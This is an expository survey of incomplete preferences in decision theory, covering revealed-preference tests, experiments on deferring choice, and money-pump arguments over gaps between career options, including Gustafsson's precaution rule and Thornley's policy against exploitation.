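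Nishimura and Ok impose two conditions on how the two relations are connected. If the agent is sure that one option is better than another, it must choose the better one. And if it chooses X over Y, and is sure that Y is at least as good as Z, it must also be willing to choose X over Z. In the jobs example, these conditions allow the agent to take either job when choosing between C and L, and either job when choosing between C and L+. But they rule out a fixed policy of always taking L over C and always taking C over L+, because an agent that is willing to take C over L+ should also be willing to take C over L. The agent's choices can therefore meet a reasonable standard of consistency without being transitive.

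### Finding gaps in patterns of choice

Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer who sees an agent choose from several menus can sometimes tell, from behaviour alone, whether it is indifferent between options or undecided because its preferences have a gap. The observer needs to know every option the agent would accept from each menu, not just the one it takes.

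| Jobs on offer | Accepted by an agent with a gap between C and L | Accepted by an agent indifferent between C and L |
|---|---|---|
| C and L | either | either |
| C and L+ | either | L+ only |
| C, L and L+ | C or L+ | L+ only |

If an agent is indifferent between two options, it accepts both or neither whenever both are available. The agent with a gap doesn't fit this pattern, because it rejects L but not C when L+ is added to the menu. This change violates the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Eliaz and Ok replace that axiom with a weaker one and show that the weaker axiom, together with some other standard assumptions, can support a theory of choice with or without risk. So even for a theorist who accepts only evidence about choices, completeness doesn't follow unless the theorist also reads each choice from a pair as a ranking.

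Eliaz and Ok's method works when, for every two options with a preference gap between them, the agent ranks some third option against one but not the other. Here, the third option is L+, which the agent prefers to L but not to C. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), this condition doesn't restrict the choices the theory can explain, and matters only when one also wants to identify the agent's indifference.

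Gerasimou (2021) points out a weakness in this method in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. If an agent may choose any maximal option, redescribing all its indifference as preference gaps leaves its predicted choices unchanged. The observer can therefore establish that the agent is not indifferent between C and L, but can't establish that it is indifferent between two banknotes. This is a problem for measuring indifference, but it doesn't support the view that gaps can't show up in behaviour.

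Gerasimou distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap more firmly by considering agents that can put off choosing. Suppose an agent chooses only when some option is at least as preferred as all the others, and otherwise defers. It will accept either of two options if it is indifferent between them, but if it has a gap between them, it will never accept either while the other is available. Redescribing indifference as a gap would therefore change the predicted behaviour. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva et al., 2022) quotes a story about the economist Thomas Schelling that fits this pattern. Schelling went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

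Incomplete preferences are harder to test for when the researcher can't pick the menus. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without the assumption of completeness, checking whether a set of choices fits the theory becomes computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. They propose tools for practical use, including for cases where the data show only some of the options a person would accept from a menu, and use them to compare complete and incomplete preferences in three existing experiments.

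### Experiments on forced and unforced choice

Most experiments on choice make people pick something, which hides any gaps in their preferences. Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, to find out what happens when people can decline. Everyone saw 26 menus, one for each combination of two or more of five headsets. The headsets had similar prices but different features. One group had to choose a headset from each menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now" instead.

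At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each person and asked for a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they picked. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6. Deferring therefore cost winners less than choosing and later changing their minds.

About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred at nearly half of the menus. Of the 154 people who could defer, 71% made choices free of cycles, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose. The difference is statistically significant when the researchers pool the two experiments, but not in either one alone.

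Much of this difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the proportion of simulated people who were consistent by luck. The corrected figures are 61% for those who could defer and 57% for those who could not. In a further experiment with money lotteries, they found no significant overall difference between the two groups.

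A questionnaire about indecisiveness gives stronger evidence that hard comparisons cause some of the inconsistency. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the third of people with the lowest scores and the third with the highest:

| Share with no cycles in their choices | Most decisive third | Least decisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

The top row is more informative because everyone in it made all 26 choices. Indecisive people contradicted themselves more often when they could not decline to choose.

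The researchers also tested the theory that people have incomplete preferences and defer when no option is best. For 81% of those who deferred, this theory fitted better than standard utility maximisation, and for 30% it fitted perfectly. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because utility maximisation predicts that nobody will ever pay to defer and so is bound to do badly with people who often did. The perfect fits are more impressive, because they require a person's choices and deferrals to follow from one stable set of preferences.

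Gerasimou's own experiment, run between 2019 and 2021, let people accept more than one option, so its data can be checked for both gaps and indifference. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards, and each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. Everyone received a pair from one randomly drawn menu, along with up to £2.40 in cash. Deferring at that menu cost 30p, changing an earlier choice cost £1.20, and anyone who had accepted everything on the menu received one of its pairs at random.

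Gerasimou analysed 273 people and counted a theory as a good fit for a person if it got at most five of that person's 50 decisions wrong, with partly correct answers counting as fractions of a mistake. For simulated people who chose at random, no theory made fewer than about 14 mistakes. When theories with complete and incomplete preferences fit a person equally well, Gerasimou classified that person as having complete preferences.

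| Best explanation | Had to choose (138) | Could defer (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete preferences, accepting any maximal option | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete preferences, deferring when no option is best | 0 | 37 |
| None of these | 61 | 61 |

In the summary that accompanies the data, Gerasimou (2026) reports overall shares of 33% for complete preferences and 22% for incomplete ones. Among people who could defer, incomplete preferences were the more common explanation. Of the 23 people who seemed to accept any maximal option, 16 had the kind of preferences that Eliaz and Ok's method requires. People who could defer were also more consistent when they did choose, with 13% making no mistakes, compared with 4% of those who always had to choose. Luck doesn't explain these mistake-free choices, since almost none of the simulated people avoided mistakes entirely,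 even on the reduced sets of menus.

Many of these preferences may not have been stable. When Gerasimou analysed the two halves of the experiment separately, only 15 of the 74 people in the deferral group who fitted some theory were best explained by the same one in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences to complete ones, and 8 moved the other way. Some people may have worked out what they wanted as they went along.

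### Asking people directly

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) instead let people say that they could not rank two options. Their main sample was 639 people recruited online. The options were gambles that paid one sum if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another sum if it was not. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made the same 50 comparisons without the last two answers.

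It is hard to give people a reason to answer honestly. If Nielsen and Rigotti had paid those who answered "I don't know" with a gamble picked at random, people who like randomising would have had a reason to give that answer. Instead, they told people that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings and use those tastes to pick a gamble in a question they had not seen. The algorithm did not use any comparison marked "I don't know". People therefore had a reason to state their clear preferences and not to mislead the algorithm by inventing others. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that some people may have misunderstood the algorithm or tried to game it, but two quite different versions produced similar answers.

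In this experiment, 39% of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles. Those people gave that answer in about 7% of their comparisons, and the rate across all participants was only about 3%. The researchers had chosen many of the gambles to be hard to compare, so gaps in preference seem to be rare when the options are simple sums of money. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting a gap rose to 76%. Jobs differ in many more ways than these gambles did, so we can infer little from the low figure about how often people have gaps in their preferences between careers.

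People seem to have answered carefully. They took longest over the pairs of gambles they could not rank, and they used "exactly the same" differently from "I don't know". Of those who reported gaps, 75% said afterwards that they had not known which gamble they preferred, and another 17% said that they had not known how to compare the gambles. People violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and comparisons they had marked as gaps or as indifference accounted for about a third of those violations.

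Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps that people did not report. They found that 95% of people at least once stated a strict preference when they were free not to, and then chose the opposite when they had to choose. Only 2% neither did this nor reported a gap, so Nielsen and Rigotti put the share of people with incomplete preferences at up to 98%. This figure deserves much less weight than the 39%, because it includes anyone who slipped once in 50 repeated comparisons. Still, people most often reversed themselves on the comparisons where others most often reported a gap, and purely random slips would not produce that pattern.

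### Rival explanations

People may decline to choose because they lack information. In the first headset experiment, people knew they could try the headsets before their final choice, so paying to defer could have been a way to buy information. In the second experiment, they could not try the headsets first, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people deferred. Nielsen and Rigotti tested the same idea with beliefs. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The share was about the same when the researchers told people the probability. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from unsettled attitudes to risk, which further facts about the dictionary would not resolve.

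A taste for randomising is harder to rule out. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe work by Agranov and Ortoleva, who found that people often change their answer when the same question is repeated, and will even pay a little to have chance decide for them. Such a person might have a complete ranking that places a coin toss between two gambles above either gamble. This ranking would violate the independence axiom, under which a toss between two equally preferred gambles is no better than either. Agranov and Ortoleva say that their evidence cannot distinguish this explanation from incomplete preferences.

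Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed the second of their experiments on mixing bets with lotteries to separate incomplete preferences from a liking for randomness. Of the people who repeatedly chose the mixture, about half always refused to pay for it. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they like randomness. According to the paper, mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference can't explain the overall pattern. Both kinds of people therefore seem to exist, and a study that only counts how often people randomise can't distinguish them.

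An older design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues also describe, uses sweetening to look for gaps in people's preferences. People could commit now to a slightly improved lottery, commit now to a slightly larger sum of cash, or keep the choice between the original lottery and the original sum open for a week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted people as having a gap if they preferred keeping the choice open over taking either improved option, since an indifferent person would have taken an improvement. But someone with complete preferences might also keep the choice open if they expected their tastes to change during the week.

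People can defer for reasons unrelated to comparing options. In the first headset experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when the menu contained a single headset, with nothing to compare it with. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis and report that including them would not have changed the main results. But 58 is large relative to the 86 people analysed in that group, which suggests that some people put off choosing out of habit, confusion or reluctance to commit. In the gift-card experiment, Gerasimou found that about 8% of people seemed to be satisficing, or taking an early option on the list that was good enough. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) examines whether people who answer repeated questions inconsistently are still learning their preferences or are indifferent.

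### From behaviour to a norm

These experiments count against the claim that gaps make no difference to behaviour. When they have an incentive to be accurate, some people report that they can't rank options. Some also pay to avoid choosing, and contradict themselves more when they have to choose. So an economist who treats every forced choice as a preference may misjudge what is good for people. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore argue that choices people make when they are unsure should not automatically count in assessments of their welfare.

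The data don't show whether people with gaps in their preferences are irrational, and the experimenters' labels can mislead on this point. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call someone rational if a complete and transitive preference explains all their choices. They call people who defer but otherwise choose consistently "not-yet-rational", because such people could still fill their gaps without giving up any preference they have. But Sen's standard requires only that people avoid options worse than another available one, so by that standard the same people may have nothing to correct.

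Both sides can also explain the link between forced choice and inconsistency. Opponents of completeness can say that people choose inconsistently when they pretend to have rankings they lack, and do better when they are allowed to admit it. Defenders can reply that people with complete preferences would not have contradicted themselves whether or not they were forced to choose. They can also point out that practice helped in the headset experiments, where the odds that someone who had to choose would make an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while people who could defer showed no clear improvement. Having to choose may have led people to discover what they wanted, or it may have led them to settle on an answer and stick to it. Their later choices would look equally consistent in either case.

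## The view that gaps make an agent exploitable

The usual practical argument against gaps in preferences is that they expose an agent to money pumps, in which it pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson gives the most careful version of this argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on this argument, which doesn't assume any of those three conditions.

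It is hard to show that a trader could exploit an agent that has gaps in its preferences but otherwise thinks clearly. The further question of whether being exploitable would make the agent irrational arises only if a trader could do this.

### Money pumps and foresight

The first published example of a money pump dates from 1955. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

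The candidate wants to make every swap, but he loses only because he considers them one at a time. If he knew which offers were coming, he could use backward induction, which means predicting his last choice and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. He would see that taking the associate professorship leads back to the start at a cost, so he would stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter test, in which the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. Even with that knowledge, the candidate would still lose money on other series of offers, because his preferences run in a circle.

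An agent with a gap between two options has no such cycle of preferences, and it does not prefer to swap either option for the other. To exploit the agent, a trader has to rely on its willingness to choose either one.

### The simple pump

Suppose the agent holds the lawyer's job, L, and has a gap between it and the clarinettist's job, C. A recruiter who can rearrange job offers proposes two swaps, and the agent knows about both from the start:

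- The agent can keep L or swap it for C.
- If it takes C, it can then keep C or swap it for L−, which is the lawyer's job with one dollar less in pay.

The agent prefers L to L−. But a dollar is far too little to close the gap between law and music, so the agent also has a gap between L− and C. Since it doesn't prefer L to C, it may make the first swap, and since it doesn't prefer C to L−, it may make the second. If it makes both, it has paid a dollar to end up with the job it started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

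The pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow each swap without requiring it. The agent could keep L, or take C and stop there, and lose nothing either way. If the agent stops at C, the recruiter has exchanged one job for another and made no money.

### Why the first swap might be a mistake

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks the simple pump reveals something. He holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, so an agent that makes both swaps has done something irrational. He then works out which swap was the mistake:

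1. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, but a series of its choices is irrational, then at least one of those choices must be irrational.
2. The second swap wasn't. By that point L has gone, and the agent prefers neither of the two jobs that are left. This step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it.
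3. So the first swap was irrational, at least if the agent goes on to make the second.
4. Whether a choice is rational now may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do. So the first swap was irrational even if the agent would have gone on to keep C.

The conclusion is a rule of precaution. An agent should not pass up an option if that leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to the worse version. An agent that follows the rule keeps L, and the recruiter gets nothing. Gustafsson also gives a shorter defence of precaution, which he considers slightly less conclusive. The agent has nothing to gain by giving up L, because it prefers neither C nor L− to L, and it might end up with L−, which is worse.

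Under the rule, the agent may take either job in a plain choice between L and C. But if the recruiter adds an offer to sell the lawyer's job back for a dollar, the agent has to keep L. This is so even if the agent is certain it would turn the offer down, because the derivation of the rule does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

Gustafsson accepts that this looks puzzling. He thinks it does because we imagine an agent with a settled way of breaking ties and feel that abandoning it at the second swap would be irrational. If abandoning it were irrational, the second swap would be the mistake and separability would be false.

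Gustafsson considers other ways to fault the second swap. The agent might assume that its earlier choice was rational and conclude that it must now keep C, since giving up L was sensible only if it was going to keep C. He replies that the agent now has no reason to care whether its earlier choice was rational, because it can no longer have L. He also thinks regret gives no grounds for faulting the second swap. An agent left with L− has reason to regret giving up L, but not turning down C, which it doesn't prefer to L−.

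In 2016 Gustafsson held a more lenient view, on which the first swap is irrational if the agent later takes L− and permissible if it later keeps C. He has since rejected that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

### The four-step pump

Given the precaution rule, Gustafsson can build a pump that doesn't leave the outcome to chance. The agent again holds L. The recruiter makes up to four offers, all of which the agent knows in advance, and stops once the agent accepts one.

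| Step | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps the lawyer's job and pays $1 (L−) | It goes to step 2 |
| 2 | It keeps the lawyer's job and pays $2 (L−−) | It goes to step 3 |
| 3 | It gets the clarinettist's job (C) | It goes to step 4 |
| 4 | It gets the clarinettist's job and pays $1 (C−) | It keeps the lawyer's job for free (L) |

The agent can keep L at no cost by refusing everything. A fee of a dollar or two on either job is again too small to close the gap. The agent reasons backwards as follows.

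At step 4, it chooses between C− and L. It has a gap between them, so it might take either.

At step 3, the agent can take C immediately or go on to a choice between C− and L. C− is a worse version of C, and the agent doesn't prefer L to C−. The precaution rule covers this situation, so the agent must take C.

At step 2, the agent knows that refusing would lead to C, so it is choosing between L−− and C. It might take either, because it has a gap between them.

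At step 1, the agent can take L− immediately or go on to what amounts to a choice between L−− and C. L−− is a worse version of L−, and the agent doesn't prefer C to L−−, so the precaution rule again requires it to take L− and pay a dollar for a job it already had.

The pump is forcing because the agent makes only one choice, and precaution requires that choice. The same caution that protected the agent from the simple pump makes it lose the dollar here. The recruiter takes no risk, because the agent hands over the money at the first step and keeps the job it came with. Gustafsson adds that if the gaps also persist when the options differ by other small amounts of money, the recruiter could run many such rounds in a row, with the largest payment at the start, and the agent would pay a large sum to make the recruiter go away.

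One might object that paying the dollar was sensible, because an agent that can't trust itself to refuse all four offers may do well to settle early. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers a similar objection about circular preferences. He agrees that the choice looks rational given the preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't count on its later choices.

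### Reasoning about steps the agent never reaches

Backward induction has a well-known weakness. The agent predicts what it would do at step 4 by assuming it will be rational there, but it may be able to reach step 4 only by making an irrational choice. An agent that has just acted irrationally has less reason to expect to be rational at the next step, so the prediction may be worthless.

Gustafsson responds by assuming less. He supposes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at steps it can reach without choosing irrationally. He then rules out the later steps one at a time.

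The agent cannot reach all four steps without making an irrational choice. If it could, it might take either option at step 4, and precaution would then make it irrational to refuse C at step 3. But refusing C is the only way to reach step 4.

Suppose next that the agent could reach step 3 without an irrational choice. It can't reach step 4 that way, so refusing C at step 3 must be irrational, and the agent would take C. At step 2 it might then take either L−− or C, so precaution makes it irrational to refuse L− at step 1. The agent therefore could not have reached step 3 without an irrational choice, which contradicts the supposition.

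Suppose finally that the agent could reach step 2 without an irrational choice, but no further. It would then have to accept L−− at step 2, so refusing L− at step 1 would mean paying two dollars instead of one, which is irrational. The agent therefore can't rationally get past step 1, and it pays the dollar there. The argument works even if one doubts whether agents should trust themselves to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

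### What the argument assumes

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists ten premises for the case against gaps. Four of them do most of the work in getting the agent to pay:

| Premise | In plain words | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree separability | Only what the agent can still reach bears on what it is rational to choose | The agent could rule out L− because it had passed up L |
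| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other | The agent might prefer L to C−, and would then keep L at step 4 |
| Future-choice independence | What the agent will in fact do later has no effect on whether its present choice is rational | Giving up L could be fine for an agent that goes on to keep C |
| Rational decomposition | An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already at fault | Making both swaps could be irrational although neither swap was |

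The other six are the cautious form of backward induction, the stipulation that a gap survives some souring, the assumption that someone could face these four offers, and three principles that connect paying for nothing with irrationality. One of those principles, as Gustafsson has it, is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to break a rule of rationality in some possible situation. It therefore doesn't matter how unlikely the offers are.

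Symmetry matters because the pump requires worse versions of both jobs. Suppose a gap survived a cut in the lawyer's pay but not even the smallest cut in the clarinettist's. The agent would prefer L to C−, so it would keep L at step 4. At step 3 it could take C or go on to L, and it would have no reason to pay for L at either of the earlier steps. So this pump would not work on an agent whose gap was one-sided.

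Convincing gaps of that kind are hard to find. Gustafsson mentions someone who can't compare existing with never existing. There may be no slightly worse way of never existing, but he sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes the agent could face in some decision. The gap between law and music, by contrast, remains when either option is made a dollar worse. Denying symmetry might save a few unusual gaps, but not the ordinary ones that make completeness controversial.

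Rational decomposition is easier to doubt. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample, which the jobs example can illustrate. If the weight on pay is 0.3, C is worth more than L, which supports swapping L for C. If the weight is 0.7, L− is worth more than C, which supports swapping C for L−. The agent accepts both weights, so it can defend each swap on its own. But it can't defend the pair, because together they replace L with L−, which is L minus a dollar and so worth less at every weight.

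Gustafsson objects that the example treats the agent as if it took each swap in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which the agent is wrongly confident that it will keep C. Gustafsson replies that a rule against making both swaps has to guide the agent at some moment, because nobody makes two choices at once. If the rule never requires the agent to refuse a particular swap, it can't keep the agent from making both. If it does require the agent to refuse the second swap after making the first, then that second swap is irrational and decomposition is true.

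This reply is good, but it does not settle the dispute. Someone who wants to condemn the pair of swaps can respond that the second swap is irrational for an agent that has given up L but permissible for one that never had L. They would then be accepting decomposition and rejecting separability. They could also accept future-choice independence, since their verdict on the second swap depends on the past. A defender of gaps therefore has more reason to attack separability than any of the other three premises.

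### A policy about options already turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

In the simple pump, an agent with this policy can trade L for C, but it won't then trade C for L−, because it has already turned down L, which it prefers to L−. It ends up with L or C and keeps its dollar.

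The policy also defeats the four-step pump. An agent that has reached step 4 has turned down C, so it won't take C− and keeps L. At step 3 it can take C or go on and keep L, and either is acceptable. At step 2 it won't take L−−, because it has already turned down L−, which it prefers. At step 1 it can pay a dollar to keep the lawyer's job, which is L−, or go on and get L or C for nothing. It prefers L to L− and doesn't prefer L− to C, so it refuses to pay, and the recruiter earns nothing.

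Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, so the agent must choose Z. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given up X to get to them.

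The policy is limited by the condition that the agent knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent gives up L for C, and then the orchestra unexpectedly folds, leaving a choice between L− and unemployment. An agent that stuck to the policy would stay unemployed because L− is worse than L, even though L is no longer available. The policy therefore needs an exception for surprises like this. But that doesn't help the money-pump argument, because Gustafsson also considers only agents that know what is coming.

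A different difficulty arises when chance determines the agent's options. The agent can't rank the teaching job against L or C, but likes it less than a coin toss between the two. A coin toss might decide whether the agent chooses between L and teaching (heads) or between C and teaching (tails). The agent might then take teaching either way, although it would prefer the plan of taking L on heads and C on tails. The policy as stated doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't turned anything down before the toss. To avoid it, the agent would have to compare whole plans at the start, rule out any plan that is worse than another, and then stick to one that remains.

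### Whether the policy fills the gaps

An agent with this policy still has incomplete preferences, even though after giving up L it chooses C over L−, as an agent that preferred C would. The policy rules out only options worse than L. The agent may still swap C for L or for the better-paid L+, and it has no preference between C and either of them. An agent that ranked C above L would refuse to swap back to L. And if an agent with this policy had never held L, it could choose L− over C.

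The suspicion is more reasonable for an agent with a long life. Each refusal adds to the list of options the agent has turned down, so an agent that never cleared the list would have less and less freedom to choose arbitrarily. If it turned down L+ for C years ago, it will now refuse L whenever C is also available, and its choices between those two jobs will look exactly like those of an agent that prefers music. But this pattern comes from its earlier choice, and a different choice then would have produced the opposite pattern.

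### Sunk costs and keeping to plans

Under the policy, the agent treats the same pair of options differently depending on how it arrived at them, which violates separability. It may choose C− over L if those are the only jobs it has been offered, but not if it has just refused C. Gustafsson made this point in an online reply to Thornley, and added that the policy wasn't new, because his book already discusses it as a form of resolute choice.

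Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in the 1980s and 1990s, means sticking to a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the boldest, the agent follows its plan even when it now prefers to do something else, which Gustafsson considers plainly irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. He thinks this concedes the argument, since an agent that has to give up its gaps to avoid a loss shouldn't have had them.

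An agent could also keep its preferences but describe its options in more detail. It might treat "L−, when I could have had L" as a different and worse option than L−, and so prefer C to it. The pump would then not work as described, because the agent would have no gap at the second swap. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example that seems to support caring about the past. A mother has one treat and is indifferent about which of her two children gets it. She tosses a coin to decide, and once it has landed, she wants to respect the result. Gustafsson says that she cares about fairness, and that a fair outcome really is different from an unfair one. Having once been able to get L for free makes no comparable difference to the lawyer's job. He acknowledges that he is restricting what an agent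 may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. A critic who rejects such restrictions could reject the argument at this point.

Thornley's policy requires no new preferences of this kind. It corresponds to the mildest version of resolute choice, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. Under this approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson agrees that his objection to acting against one's preferences doesn't apply here, and that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to be conservative in this way.

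He denies that rationality requires it. Suppose the agent planned to keep L and has reached step 4, where it can have L or C−. When it made the plan, it didn't prefer L to C−. It presumably ruled out ending with C− only because it could have had C instead. C is no longer available, so the agent now has no reason to avoid C−. Gustafsson says the same of the simple pump in his reply to Thornley. L− isn't worse than anything the agent can still get, and it shouldn't matter to the agent that it could have chosen L earlier. Missing out on L is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a ticket.

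According to *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. But an agent can remember every option it has turned down and still ask why those options should matter now. Gustafsson says poor memory was never his objection.

The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging than it sounds, however. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive would rather be doing something else, but an agent that refuses L− because it once turned down L gives up nothing it would rather have. Its preferences leave the choice open, so it has to decide on some other basis, and using its history guarantees that it won't end up with L− after turning down L. This makes the policy sensible, but it doesn't yet show that departing from it would be irrational. The defender of gaps needs that stronger claim to block the argument for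 precaution.

### Where the dispute stands

Gustafsson and Thornley agree on how the pumps work. An agent with gaps will pay at step 1 if it obeys both separability and the precaution rule, but not if it follows Thornley's policy. So a trader can't take money from every agent with gaps. Gustafsson would regard that as beside the point. When the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that agents with circular preferences could also protect themselves by regulating their choices, Gustafsson replied in *Money-Pump Arguments* that avoiding the loss doesn't show that the preferences are rational.

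His positive case therefore depends on separability, which he argues for but does not prove. He argues that a past opportunity gives an agent no reason to choose one way or the other now. Many people find that compelling when the agent's preferences favour one of the remaining options. The argument is less clear when the preferences favour none of them, because then the remaining options don't give the agent a decisive reason either.

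Separability also has a practical advantage, because an agent that respects it can solve a long problem piece by piece from the end, without tracking how it reached each point. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that giving up separability means giving up this method, called dynamic programming. He proposes forms of resolute choice, based on cooperation between an agent's successive "selves", that prevent money pumps and other clearly worse strategies while keeping the computation manageable. His proposals concern agents that depart from expected utility theory in general, not only agents with gaps. They are evidence that agents can keep to plans without impossible amounts of calculation, but they leave open whether rationality ever requires agents to keep to plans.

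Gustafsson also argues that wanting to avoid money pumps can't be the whole reason for adopting the policy, because an agent could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences. This holds if the agent has no other reason to keep its gaps. But an agent that has thought hard about law and music and found no ranking it can endorse would have to invent one to complete its preferences. The policy would save it the same dollar without requiring it to invent a ranking. Which remedy makes more sense depends on whether the agent had a good reason for the gap.

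## The view that conflicting values make gaps rational

An agent might have a good reason for a gap if its options serve different values and nothing settles how much of one value is worth a given amount of another. For example, if there is no correct exchange rate between the lawyer's higher pay and the clarinettist's more meaningful work, an agent that declines to rank the two jobs may still understand them well. Most philosophers who defend gaps in this way are pluralists, who think there are several basic values.

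Values can conflict without producing a gap. Greek mathematicians discovered that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of measurement, but the diagonal is plainly longer. Goods without a common unit can also be easy to rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes in *Hard Choices* (2017) that no unit measures both a lifetime achievement and a slice of apple pie, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being. Defenders of gaps therefore have to show that some options can't be ranked even roughly.

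### The small-improvement argument

Their best-known argument uses sweetening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of it in Savage's work and an early version in a 1958 paper by Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who had no preference between keeping her virtue and taking $1,000. She preferred $1,500 to $1,000, of course, but she didn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue. With the two careers in place of de Sousa's example, the argument runs:

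1. The agent prefers neither C (the clarinettist's job) nor L (the lawyer's job) to the other.
2. The agent prefers L+ (the lawyer's job with a raise) to L.
3. The agent does not prefer L+ to C.
4. If the agent were indifferent between C and L, then, since it prefers L+ to L, it would prefer L+ to C.
5. So the agent is not indifferent between C and L.
6. So the agent has a gap between C and L, and its preferences are incomplete.

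Step 4 relies on transitivity, because it assumes that someone who prefers one option to a second, and is indifferent between the second and a third, must prefer the first to the third. Some versions of the argument don't mention transitivity. Chang's, for example, relies on the principle that equally good options can replace each other in any comparison. But Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this principle implies the same form of transitivity.

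The argument shows that an agent with the attitudes in its first three premises has a gap. Whether it also shows that gaps can be rational depends on whether a rational agent could have those attitudes, and philosophers often appeal to value to defend the claim that one could. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. Neither seems better as a career, and an extra $1,000 in salary doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the philosophical one. Critics suggested that the money improves the legal career only *as a legal career*, which would mean that the argument switches standards halfway through. Chang answers by comparing a career in corporate law with one in public-interest law, where the same pattern appears even though both are judged as legal careers.

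### Whether we are only ignorant

The philosopher Donald Regan thought that, for any two things described fully enough, either one is better than the other or the two are exactly equal in value. On this view, someone who can't rank law against music should conclude only that they don't know which is better. Anyone who accepted premises 1 and 3 on the basis of that difficulty would then be mistaking their own ignorance for a discovery about the careers.

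However, ignorance doesn't easily explain why the raise makes no difference. Suppose the agent thinks the correct weight on pay is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The average weight is then 0.5, so an agent that went by expected value would prefer L+ to C, just as an agent with equal weights does. If the agent doesn't prefer L+, either its probabilities are unsettled too or ignorance isn't the whole explanation.

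Chang first replies to Regan that people can hardly be ignorant about some matters. Someone tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what further fact could show that one of the drinks had really tasted better to them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the first drink might fade before the person tastes the second, so Chang switches to an example of two dresses that a person can look at side by side.

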